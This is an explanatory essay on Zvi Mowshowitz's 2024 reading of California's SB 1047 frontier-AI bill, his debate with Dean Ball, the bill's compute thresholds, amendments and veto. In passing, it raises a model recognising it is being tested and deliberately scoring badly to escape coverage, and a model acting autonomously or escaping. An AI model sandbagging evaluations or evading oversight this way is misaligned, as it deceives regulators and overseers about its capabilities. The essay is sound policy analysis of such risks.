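# Zvi Mowshowitz's February 2024 reading of California's SB 1047

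## What was SB 1047, and what did Mowshowitz say about it?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act, was a proposed California law on the safety of the largest AI models. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed a heavily amended version that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

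On 14 February, a week after the bill appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) published *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a long section-by-section commentary, on the web forum LessWrong. He concluded that it was a good-faith bill that would burden almost nobody, and he thought it might be too weak.

### Training, FLOP and open weights

The AI models at issue consist mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. A computer runs the model on a large body of data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each arithmetic operation in this process is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP roughly measures the size of the training run.

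The bill's main figure was 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The bill also defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so it would take longer in practice.

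After training a model, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish them, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can download a published, or "open-weight", model, run it and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The bill used the term "open-source" for a model that its maker offers freely and that people "may" freely modify and redistribute. Mowshowitz disliked the word "may" because he thought a model should also count as open-source if its licence forbids changes but anyone can make them anyway.

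### Where the bill came from and what was in it

SB 1047's forerunner was SB 294, which Wiener unveiled in 2023. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described it as a framework under which AI labs would test their most advanced models and disclose to the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, written by a supporter, attributes part of the impulse for the legislation to the blogger's acquaintance, who explained AI risk to a state senator after working out the pitch on the car ride to his office.

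The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three advocacy groups as co-sponsors of the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener argued that the state should act because Congress had not come close to passing such a law. He was also well placed to try, since he had just become chair of the state Senate's budget committee, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*.

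California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is nineteen pages long as introduced. Most of its substance is in a new chapter of the Business and Professions Code, which is why the section numbers have five digits.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Section 2 | Findings on the promise of AI and on its possible use in weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
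| 22602 | Definitions, including "covered model", the class of models subject to the bill |
| 22603 | Developers' duties before training, after training and before release, with an exemption for models whose developers could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
| 22604 | Customer checks by operators of computing clusters |
| 22605 | Public price schedules for covered models and computing clusters |
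| 22606 | Lawsuits by the Attorney General, and penalties |
| 22607 | Protection for whistleblowers |
| 11547.6 (Government Code) | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division |
| 11547.7 (Government Code) | CalCompute, a public computing cluster |
| Sections 6 to 9 | Standard legal provisions, such as severability |

### The post and the exchange with Dean Ball

Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter known in the AI world for its very long weekly round-ups of the field's news. The first half of his post on SB 1047 is a close reading of the bill, with notes on each section in order, some only a line long. The second half is a reply to Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* and at the time had ties to Stanford's Hoover Institution.

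Ball wrote about SB 1047 before Mowshowitz did, publishing *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in the same week that Wiener introduced the bill. He charged that it would create a sweeping regulatory regime, apply the precautionary principle to all AI development, and effectively outlaw new open-source models, possibly across the whole United States. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the article on the blog Marginal Revolution, and Mowshowitz found it there. Mowshowitz's reply was somewhat hasty. He gave the title as "California's Effort to Strange AI" and at one point called its author "Bell". He complained scornfully that people raise the same alarm at every proposal to regulate AI, whatever it contains, and wrote that either he or Ball must be "extremely mistaken" about SB 1047.

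Ball replied the week after his original article, in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, where he called Mowshowitz "consistently thoughtful and probing". He kept his position on the main points, but conceded that he should have written that the bill would outlaw new open-source *foundation* models, meaning the large models that others build on. He also objected to the suggestion that he opposed all regulation of AI, and mentioned his forthcoming article in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models.

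Much of the disagreement was about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz thought critics were imagining a state that enforces every law to the letter, and he joked that such a state would have everyone in jail within a week. Ball replied that he knew of no other practical way to analyse a proposed law than to assume officials could enforce it roughly as written. He was not reassured that officials could use discretion, since everything would then depend on who exercised it.

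Mowshowitz's assumptions about how people would read the bill are somewhat at odds. In his close reading, he looked for loopholes in the wording, assuming developers would use them, but in his replies to Ball he relied partly on officials and judges to read the bill generously. Both assumptions could be correct, because a company's lawyers and a state prosecutor have different reasons for reading a statute. But the second is a prediction about enforcement, which the bill's text cannot settle. His better replies to Ball rest on the bill's definitions.

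### A helpful bill, and possibly a weak one

Mowshowitz called the bill a good-faith effort with many good ideas, and expected it to be net helpful. He praised its structure in particular, because a developer whose model was not near the frontier would carry only a very small burden. He put this more strongly when arguing against Ball, writing that the law would do essentially nothing to anyone outside a handful of companies unless a safety incident occurred. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a client alert dated 20 February from a law firm with no stake in the dispute, similarly described the bill's threshold as extremely high.

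Mowshowitz's doubts were the opposite of Ball's. He saw potential loopholes in several places and thought the bill did not yet deal seriously with existential threats, meaning human extinction caused by AI or a permanent loss of human control over it. He considered the findings in Section 2 a missed opportunity to mention these threats. He is right that the findings omit them; the dangers listed are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities". He also thought the whole bill followed a Washington habit of anticipating particular harms and checking for each one. That approach could fail with a model that had abilities nobody had predicted, or one that could tell it was being tested.

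The bill addressed the risk of a model acting on its own more than Mowshowitz's summary might suggest. Under section 22603, a developer without an exemption could not train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that "the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The definition of a safety incident also included the "escape" of a model's weights. But the bill still relied on the developer to foresee the danger, which was the source of his worry.

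Mowshowitz's bluntest remark was that anyone who wanted to ignore the law probably could. He did not argue for this at length, but two other passages help explain it. He feared that the penalties were too weak, and he doubted California's reach, writing that the state could presumably impose its will on the biggest companies for now, but presumably not once AI became actively dangerous. He was generally against California acting as if it were the federal government, even in a good cause, and he saw a possible trap in which determined companies could escape the state's rules while Congress never passed any of its own. If he was right, most of the bill's early benefit would have come from companies that were willing to comply. He seems to have accepted that, describing the bill as a good beginning that would be useful against the more ordinary kinds of catastrophe and that later law could build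 on.

### The side provisions

Four parts of the bill had little to do with how developers test their models, and Mowshowitz dealt with each in a few lines.

Section 22604 required anyone operating a computing cluster to check customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, confirm the information every year, and keep its records for seven years. It also had to be able to shut everything down in an emergency. Mowshowitz compared this to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, and had no complaint. He got one detail wrong, writing that operators must check whether customers are trying to *train* a covered model, when the clause on the customer's intentions says "deploy", which means putting a finished model to use. His version makes more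 sense, since training sets the threshold, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that a June amendment replaced "deploy" with "train".

**Public prices.** Section 22605 required developers who sold access to a covered model, and operators of clusters, to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule. It also banned unlawful discrimination and noncompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. Mowshowitz wondered why the bill would forbid what is already illegal. He worried more that sellers might become something like common carriers, such as railways, which must serve everyone on standard terms, and so be unable to choose their customers or strike deals. He saw the rule's appeal but also clear economic costs.

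The bill's wording was somewhat gentler than he feared. It allowed prices to differ by quality and quantity, and it left access subject to the developer's terms of service. He also described the duty as applying to all sellers of "inference" (running a trained model to get answers from it), but it applied only to developers who sold access to covered models. Still, he had noticed a real difficulty, because the February text had no exception even for a university discount. By the 20 March version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, cluster operators could offer free or preferential access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research.

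Under SB 1047's whistleblower provision, Section 22607, a developer could not stop employees from reporting suspected breaches of the safety duties to the Attorney General, or retaliate against those who did. Mowshowitz found it odd that such a clause should be necessary and saw "only the normal stuff" in it. That is about right, since the section builds on existing provisions of California's Labor Code, adding a duty to notify staff of their rights and a power for the Attorney General to publish complaints. Later amendments broadened the section, and the final version also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

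The bill directed California's Department of Technology to commission consultants to create CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems* presented this as a way for startups, researchers and community groups to take part in building large AI systems. Mowshowitz called it "a terrible idea". He saw no reason for public involvement, though he gave no further argument, and said that with no budget attached it might not matter much. The bill indeed provided no money, and the section was to take effect only if a future budget act paid for it. By the final version, the plan had shrunk to a consortium that would write a framework for such a cluster.

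### From February to the veto

Mowshowitz later recalled in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation* that the bill had received relatively little attention until a burst of objections spread across Twitter and Substack in the spring. By then legislators had begun amending it, and the bill tracker Legiplex shows amendments from 20 March to 22 August. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting chiefly that it singled out models by their size and cost.

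Two phrases that people now attach to the February post come from these later months. "Limited duty exemption" replaced the introduced text's term "positive safety determination" in April and was removed from the bill in June. In a follow-up post, *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz judged that the exemption mostly kept the old mechanism and made it clearer. "Light touch" was Wiener's own description of the bill in a July radio interview, Connecticut Public's *Calif. bill would take steps to ensure AI models won't cause catastrophic events* (2024). It fairly summarizes Mowshowitz's view of the burden but leaves out his fear that the bill was too weak.

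Mowshowitz opened his post with a prediction market he had set up, where people could bet on the question *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* Under its rules, a version so gutted that it did essentially nothing would not have counted as a yes. He never had to make that judgment because the bill was vetoed, and the market resolved NO on 29 September.

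## Which AI models would the bill have covered?

Almost every duty in SB 1047 applied only to a "covered model", so much of the argument between Mowshowitz and Ball came down to that definition. Section 22602(f) of the State of California's text of 7 February gave three ways for a model to qualify:

- **Compute:** its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024".
- **Performance:** one could reasonably expect "similar performance" from it on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models.
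- **General capability:** it fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but had otherwise similar general capability.

Taken literally, "in 2024" limits the compute clause to models trained in that year, so a much larger model trained in 2025 could have qualified only through its performance. Mowshowitz did not address this and read the clause as covering any model above 10^26 operations. He liked the general-capability clause, which would have made it harder for a developer to avoid coverage by holding down a model's score on one test. Ball, in *Hyperdimensional*, found the same clause baffling. The text did not define "relevant threshold" or say what a model had to be "similar" to, and he could imagine officials applying the clause to every general-purpose language model.

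### How large is 10^26 FLOP?

A common rule of thumb for the computing power that goes into a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, running the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

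Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, so each training token required about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the whole training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under the formula. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with the same model.

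The leading closed models of early 2024 were in the same range. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a few weeks after Mowshowitz's post. These figures are rough. Epoch AI inferred the Claude figure from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

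Wiener had deliberately set the threshold above every existing model. In a statement that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, he argued that performance rises fairly predictably with computing power, that existing models already showed warning signs, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing. The number also matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

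### The dispute over startups and open models

Since no known model had reached 10^26, only the other two clauses could have covered any model that existed in February 2024. Mowshowitz thought at most three models qualified: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and, though he was not sure, Claude. He counted no open-weight models, because none came close to OpenAI's models in performance.

Mowshowitz acknowledged that a few open models might match GPT-4 on benchmarks because their developers had tuned them to the tests. He advised those developers to stop doing that, or to point out that users clearly preferred GPT-4. The second option is a slightly awkward defence, since the clause referred to benchmarks and the developer would have to argue that its own scores were misleading.

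Ball worried that, as models became more efficient, the bill would reach startups as well as large corporations if it covered any model that performed well enough, whatever it cost to train. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had hundreds of billions of parameters in 2022, and by early 2024 new open models with a small fraction of that number were matching it almost weekly. Mowshowitz replied that the only open developers who might have to worry were Meta and Mistral, "not small start-ups". Ball pointed out that Mistral was itself a startup, less than a year old and almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees, whereas Meta had more than 60,000. He expected open models to match GPT-4 as they had matched GPT-3.5, and said he was concerned about the coming years rather than current models.

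Mowshowitz and Ball were partly talking about different years, and they also had different capability thresholds in mind. Mowshowitz took "similar" to mean similar to the current state of the art, which keeps advancing, so Meta and Mistral would have a problem only if OpenAI took a long time to release GPT-5. Ball treated the threshold as fixed at GPT-4's level while everyone else caught up with it.

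The February text does not settle this. The phrase "state-of-the-art" describes the models that the benchmarks usually measure. "Similar" could just as well refer back to models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP, and no such models existed. Ball was right that the clause lacked a reference point, and Mowshowitz was too confident in calling its meaning "clear as day".

### From a moving bar to a fixed one

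The version of 20 March supplied the missing reference point. Its performance clause covered any model that could be expected to do at least as well, on common benchmarks of general performance, as a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". The phrase "in 2024" also remained in the compute clause by mistake. According to a footnote in the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the drafters had meant to remove it from that clause, and Wiener had agreed to delete it. The phrase stayed in the performance clause, where it fixed the bar at the standard of 2024.

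Mowshowitz adopted this reading in his follow-up post in May, after rereading the bill. He lowered his count of existing covered models from at most three to probably zero, because GPT-4 and its rivals had all used less than 10^26 FLOP. The one possible exception was "Llama-3 400B", a model still in training that Meta later released as Llama 3.1 405B. He placed the performance bar between GPT-4 and the future GPT-5. He took it to mean the performance expected from a good training run of 10^26 FLOP, so one company's botched run would not lower the bar for everyone. He suggested that the drafters spell this out and say which date in 2024 they meant.

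A fixed performance threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same computing power. Mowshowitz accepted this. He could imagine smaller models performing like GPT-5 by 2027, which would bring many more companies under the bill, but he did not think being cheaper to train made a model less dangerous.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the clause was anticompetitive because a company that matched the leaders with a smaller model would not get lower compliance costs. Mowshowitz answered that the bill's target had always been advanced capability, and that 10^26 FLOP was just the best available approximation of it. This defence is coherent, but it means accepting much of what Ball had said in February, because an efficient startup would eventually be covered and, on this view, should be.

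The Judiciary Committee was still unhappy with the new wording and asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used." Wiener promised to work on it.

### How the forecasts turned out

No model released in 2024 is known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first in its data to do so. Mowshowitz had thought a year without such a model unlikely. The lack of one would have made the March wording hard to apply, since officials would have had to compare new models with a 2024 model above that threshold when none existed.

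Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. Its 2026 summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26. It is uncertain how many other models have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because developers now disclose little about training. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Although one company can account for several of these models, a compute threshold that concerned a handful of companies in 2024 would probably have covered more companies before the end of the decade.

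Ball's forecast about open models came true within the year. In December 2024, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek V3 is not on Epoch AI's list of 33 models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP, so its training probably used less than a tenth of the bill's compute threshold.

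Matching GPT-4o did not necessarily mean reaching the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because GPT-4o itself used less than that, by Epoch AI's estimate. But open-weight models cannot have taken much longer to reach the threshold. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, and its later figure, for the period since January 2026, is four months. With a lag of that size, open-weight models would have passed the best public models of 2024 by around spring 2025. Under the March wording, then, the bill would probably have covered several open-weight models before it had been in force for long.

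Under Mowshowitz's moving bar, the result is less clear because it depends on whether officials would have considered a model four months behind the state of the art "similar" to it. If they had, the leading open-weight models would have been covered more or less permanently. General scores can also mislead about the particular dangers the bill was concerned with. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, a wider gap than in general ability.

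### The derivative-model loophole

Most people who work with open-weight models adapt an existing one, often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new data. The bill called the result a "derivative model" and put the main duties on the developers of nonderivative models. The February definition included any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model and any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model.

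In February Mowshowitz treated this as straightforward good news for open-source developers: "If your model is a derivative of an existing model, you're fine, that's it." Ball was less sure, because someone who fine-tunes Llama has trained it independently of Meta but has not made an independent model. Even if Mowshowitz was right, Ball argued, the freedom to adapt open foundation models would be worth little if the bill's duties kept companies from releasing new ones.

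By May, Mowshowitz had seen another problem, which was that the definition put no limit on further training. He imagined a firm called Acme that trains Llama-3 400B with another 10^27 FLOP to produce "Acme-5", a model as capable as GPT-5. Acme would have used about 26 times as much computing power as Meta, yet Acme-5 would still count as a modified copy of Llama. Acme would therefore have no duties, and Meta would be answerable for a model that was almost entirely Acme's work.

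At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Llama itself would have come under the bill only if it met the performance clause. If it did not, the bill might not have given any developer duties for Acme-5.

Critics had noticed the same gap. Quintin Pope observed that enough extra training could make any open model dangerous, even a harmless one, and another commenter thought the same logic might extend to releasing untrained weights. Mowshowitz expected regulators and courts to reject such absurd results, but saw no reason to rely on that. He proposed that a model should stop counting as derivative once the additional training used 25% of the original computing power or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The new developer would then take over all the responsibility.

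For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would have been about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Acme would have used 100 times that much. The 10^26 cap would have mattered only for original models trained with more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about the amount used for Grok-3.

The fix left the original developer responsible for what others could make the model do with a small amount of extra training. Nick Moran compared this to banning the sale of blank books because of what buyers might write in them. He gave the example of a model that had learned no chemistry until someone fine-tuned it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed when the fine-tuning was cheap, because the original developer had then done nearly all the work, while nearly all the work in a book is the writing. He agreed that the model was more like a blank book if fine-tuning it cost about as much as the original training.

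### Later versions of the definition

In early June, Wiener removed the performance clause. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 FLOP *and* more than $100 million worth of computing power in training, at market prices. Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The old bill would have grown stricter over time as smaller models became able to meet its fixed standard, while the new one would grow looser as computing became cheaper and $100 million bought a larger training run.

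Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP might cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching the bill's $100 million threshold, so cost alone would determine which models were covered. Mowshowitz hoped the practical effect would be small, because the biggest companies would soon be spending far more than $100 million.

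The same amendments closed the derivative loophole almost as Mowshowitz had suggested, with a 25% limit but no 10^26 cap. He called this change "The Big Fix". Developers who let others fine-tune their models would also have had to give them enough information to tell when they had crossed the limit.

| Version | New models covered | Models built on another model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or similar performance or general capability | Derivative, however much further training |
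| 20 March | Over 10^26 FLOP, or performance expected from that much in 2024 | Unchanged |
| Early June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | No longer derivative above 25% of the original compute |
| Committee proposal, 18 June | The same until 2027, then a FLOP figure set by the Frontier Model Division, with the $100 million minimum kept | Covered from 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning of a covered model |
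| August | Over $100 million and, initially, over 10^26 FLOP | Covered above $10 million and, initially, 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning |

The 18 June changes came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which noted that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. Because models trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day prove dangerous, or those trained with 10^26 might prove harmless, the committee let the new state office revise the FLOP figures from 2027. Only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

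The committee also doubted the fine-tuning limit. An original developer would have remained responsible for any fine-tuning below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a third of the minimum for a new covered model, and the committee was not sure that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across that range. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on around 200,000, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behaviour.

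The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning came later in the summer. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, described it as the point at which whoever fine-tuned a model became responsible for it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the same figure for the bill that reached the governor.

### Newsom's objection to a size threshold

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations used to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made nearly the same complaint in the spring, calling the bill's definition both too broad and too narrow.

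Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system. It did not consider whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before setting rules, and thought a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, but he wanted that law to follow the evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

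He had a point about size. Only three months after the veto, DeepSeek V3 came close to GPT-4o with much less computing power than the bill required for coverage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, despite its record-sized training, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The bill's performance clause would have partly addressed this by covering small models that matched the large ones, but legislators had removed it in June. His objection about specialised models, however, applied to every version of the bill. A system that was excellent at designing pathogens and poor at everything else would have escaped coverage under both the compute test and any test of general performance.

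Mowshowitz rejected the idea of regulating uses instead. He argued that if developers build dangerous systems without precautions, the state will have no way to enforce rules about their use on users, let alone on the systems themselves. His argument is strongest for open-weight models, since anyone can run a downloaded copy in private. Although Newsom preferred to look at actual risk, he later accepted a compute threshold, again 10^26 FLOP, in SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025.

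## What would a developer have had to do, and when was it exempt?

Once a model was covered, its developer's duties depended on whether it might have a "hazardous capability". In the State of California's February text, this meant that someone could use the model to enable one of these "critical harms":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
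- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to a covered model, so a model that only repeated information found in any library would not qualify. A capability still counted if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

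These conditions matter for Quintin Pope's argument that cybercrime could be enough to ban the best open-weight model, even if the criminals would have done just as well without it. According to the FBI, cybercriminals caused about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023. If 5% of them used the model, it would play a part in about $625 million of damage a year. But ordinary online fraud is neither an attack on critical infrastructure nor a crime that a model commits on its own, and losses that would have happened anyway fail the "significantly more difficult" test. Only the vague fourth item left some room for Pope's reading. Mowshowitz took it to mean acute, severe harm and suggested that the drafters say so explicitly.

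The comparison's baseline was a world without any covered model. This baseline made sense because otherwise two companies selling equally good hacking models could each claim that criminals would have used the other's. But by May Mowshowitz had noticed that a covered model might also make criminals' ordinary work easier, such as running a payroll, and so look hazardous when it was not. He proposed comparing each model with safe covered models instead, and in June he welcomed an amendment that did roughly this.

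The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out the opposite problem in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. A robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the definition, because its creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee replaced the comparison with a narrower exclusion, for harms that come from publicly accessible information.

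### The determination before training

Suppose that in 2024 a company called Halden wants to train a language model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the bill's threshold. Under section 22603(a) of the February text, Halden first has to decide whether it can make a "positive safety determination". This requires it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications, including further training, new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. Mowshowitz was very happy that the bill covered later modifications, because "scaffolding", the software people build around a model to make it more capable, would count.

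Halden makes the determination itself. It sends its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, the bill's new state office, and does not have to wait for an answer. Most of section 22603 then no longer applies to the model, although Halden must still re-examine its safeguards periodically and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Mowshowitz found it odd that sustained unsafe behaviour by a model did not count as an incident if a user had requested it. But a separate clause covered unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, so the worst of these cases would probably have counted.

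Ball, in *Hyperdimensional*, doubted that any developer could honestly make such a determination. He had GPT-4 write an email in which a hacker, posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant, asked all employees to reset their passwords. Whether that email leads to a disaster depends on the plant's security, which the AI developer knows nothing about. Ball added that developers can forecast a model's scores on coarse benchmarks before training, but not every specific ability it will have.

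The email is a weak example, since a hacker can easily get one written without a covered model. Ball's point about forecasting is better. Mowshowitz had already made a similar one, writing that if a model is worth training, its developer probably cannot know in advance that it is safe. Both arguments imply that a company at the frontier would usually have had to start training without a determination.

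### Exemption by benchmark

Paragraph (a)(2) gives Halden an easier route to the determination if its model will score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or another model that already has a positive safety determination. The first option would mainly have helped developers whose large training runs produced poor models. The second would have mattered more, because one company's careful testing could have let developers of weaker models make the determination too.

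Mowshowitz overstated how far this exemption went. He told Ball that a model would count as safe as soon as someone else had a substantially better one. But a better model would not have helped Halden if it had no determination of its own because its developer could not rule out a hazardous capability. The rule was stricter than Mowshowitz claimed in the case where strictness mattered. By May he was describing the condition correctly, and in June he wrote of being behind the "non-hazardous capabilities frontier".

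He also saw four ways in which the benchmark route could fail:

- A developer might lower its own model's scores, for instance by leaving out relevant training data. Or an earlier developer might have inflated its scores, so that a rival could come in lower just by not cheating.
- The model might recognise that it is being tested and choose to do badly, perhaps with its developer's encouragement.
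- The forecast might be wrong.
- The benchmarks might not measure what matters.

A model that hid its abilities would have been a problem mostly after training, since one that does not yet exist cannot hide anything.

Subdivision (h) of the bill provided a partial safeguard by not counting "unreasonable" determinations. Halden's determination would be unreasonable if Halden ignored a foreseeable weakness in its testing and got a wrong answer as a result. A weakness was "foreseeable" if it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division or an organisation that either of those offices cited. The safeguard therefore covered known weaknesses, but Halden would not have been at fault for missing a new one.

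By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had an extra condition for exemption. The lower-scoring model must also not have "greater general capability" than the one it was compared with. A capable model that scored badly would therefore not have been exempt, provided that someone noticed its capability.

### Training without a determination

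Now suppose Halden's model will be the best in the world, and it cannot make the determination. It may still train the model, but section 22603(b) gives it a list of things to do before it starts:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers with large resources
- build the capability to shut the model down promptly
- implement all "covered guidance", a collection of official guidance, industry practice and technical standards
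- write a safety and security protocol, send it to the Frontier Model Division, review it every year and make senior staff responsible for carrying it out
- refrain from training if there remains an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm

Writing the protocol would have been most of the developer's work. It had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. It had to name the tests and results that would justify a later determination, explain how outside experts would try to bring out dangerous abilities, and give enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to describe the conditions that would require a shutdown.

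This list was central to the dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a possible danger before anyone has proved it is real. Ball charged that the bill applied this principle to developers before they had trained a model. Mowshowitz replied that he saw no such rule. He considered the determination an "escape clause" that let a developer avoid the other requirements if it could show in advance that its model was safe. A developer that could not do so would train the model and certify it afterwards, and precautions would come up only if that failed too. He added that "no one is saying you cannot train, unless I am missing something?"

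Mowshowitz omitted the last item on the list, paragraph (b)(9), which Ball had quoted in full in the article Mowshowitz was answering. He also got the order wrong, placing the security measures, shutdown capability and protocol after a failed attempt to certify the finished model, when they were due before training. Ball pointed this out in his rebuttal and called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong", though he quoted only the first three duties and did not press the point about the ban on training.

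But Ball's account was misleading too. He described a "regulatory process" before training that might last months or even years, and wrote that models without a determination would live under California's thumb. Halden would have had paperwork to do, but no official had to approve its protocol or let it start training. And (b)(9) prohibited training only if an *unreasonable* risk remained, presumably after the company had put its protections in place. A company that kept its model on well-guarded servers could usually have argued that no such risk remained. The bill was precautionary because it required safeguards against a danger nobody had yet demonstrated, but it did not require developers to prove safety before training.

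The California Chamber of Commerce later went further than Ball, arguing that developers were in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had made the determination. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this argument with approval. But the Chamber had misread the bill, since subdivision (b) set out duties for developers who trained a model without a determination.

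### Covered guidance

Ball worried about the duty to implement "all covered guidance" because the guidance came from so many sources. It included applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also included industry best practices, any safety standards that experts at universities or nonprofits "commonly or generally" accepted, and the applicable standards of standards-setting organisations. Ball stressed that developers had to follow all of it, and asked sarcastically whether the sources would never contradict one another.

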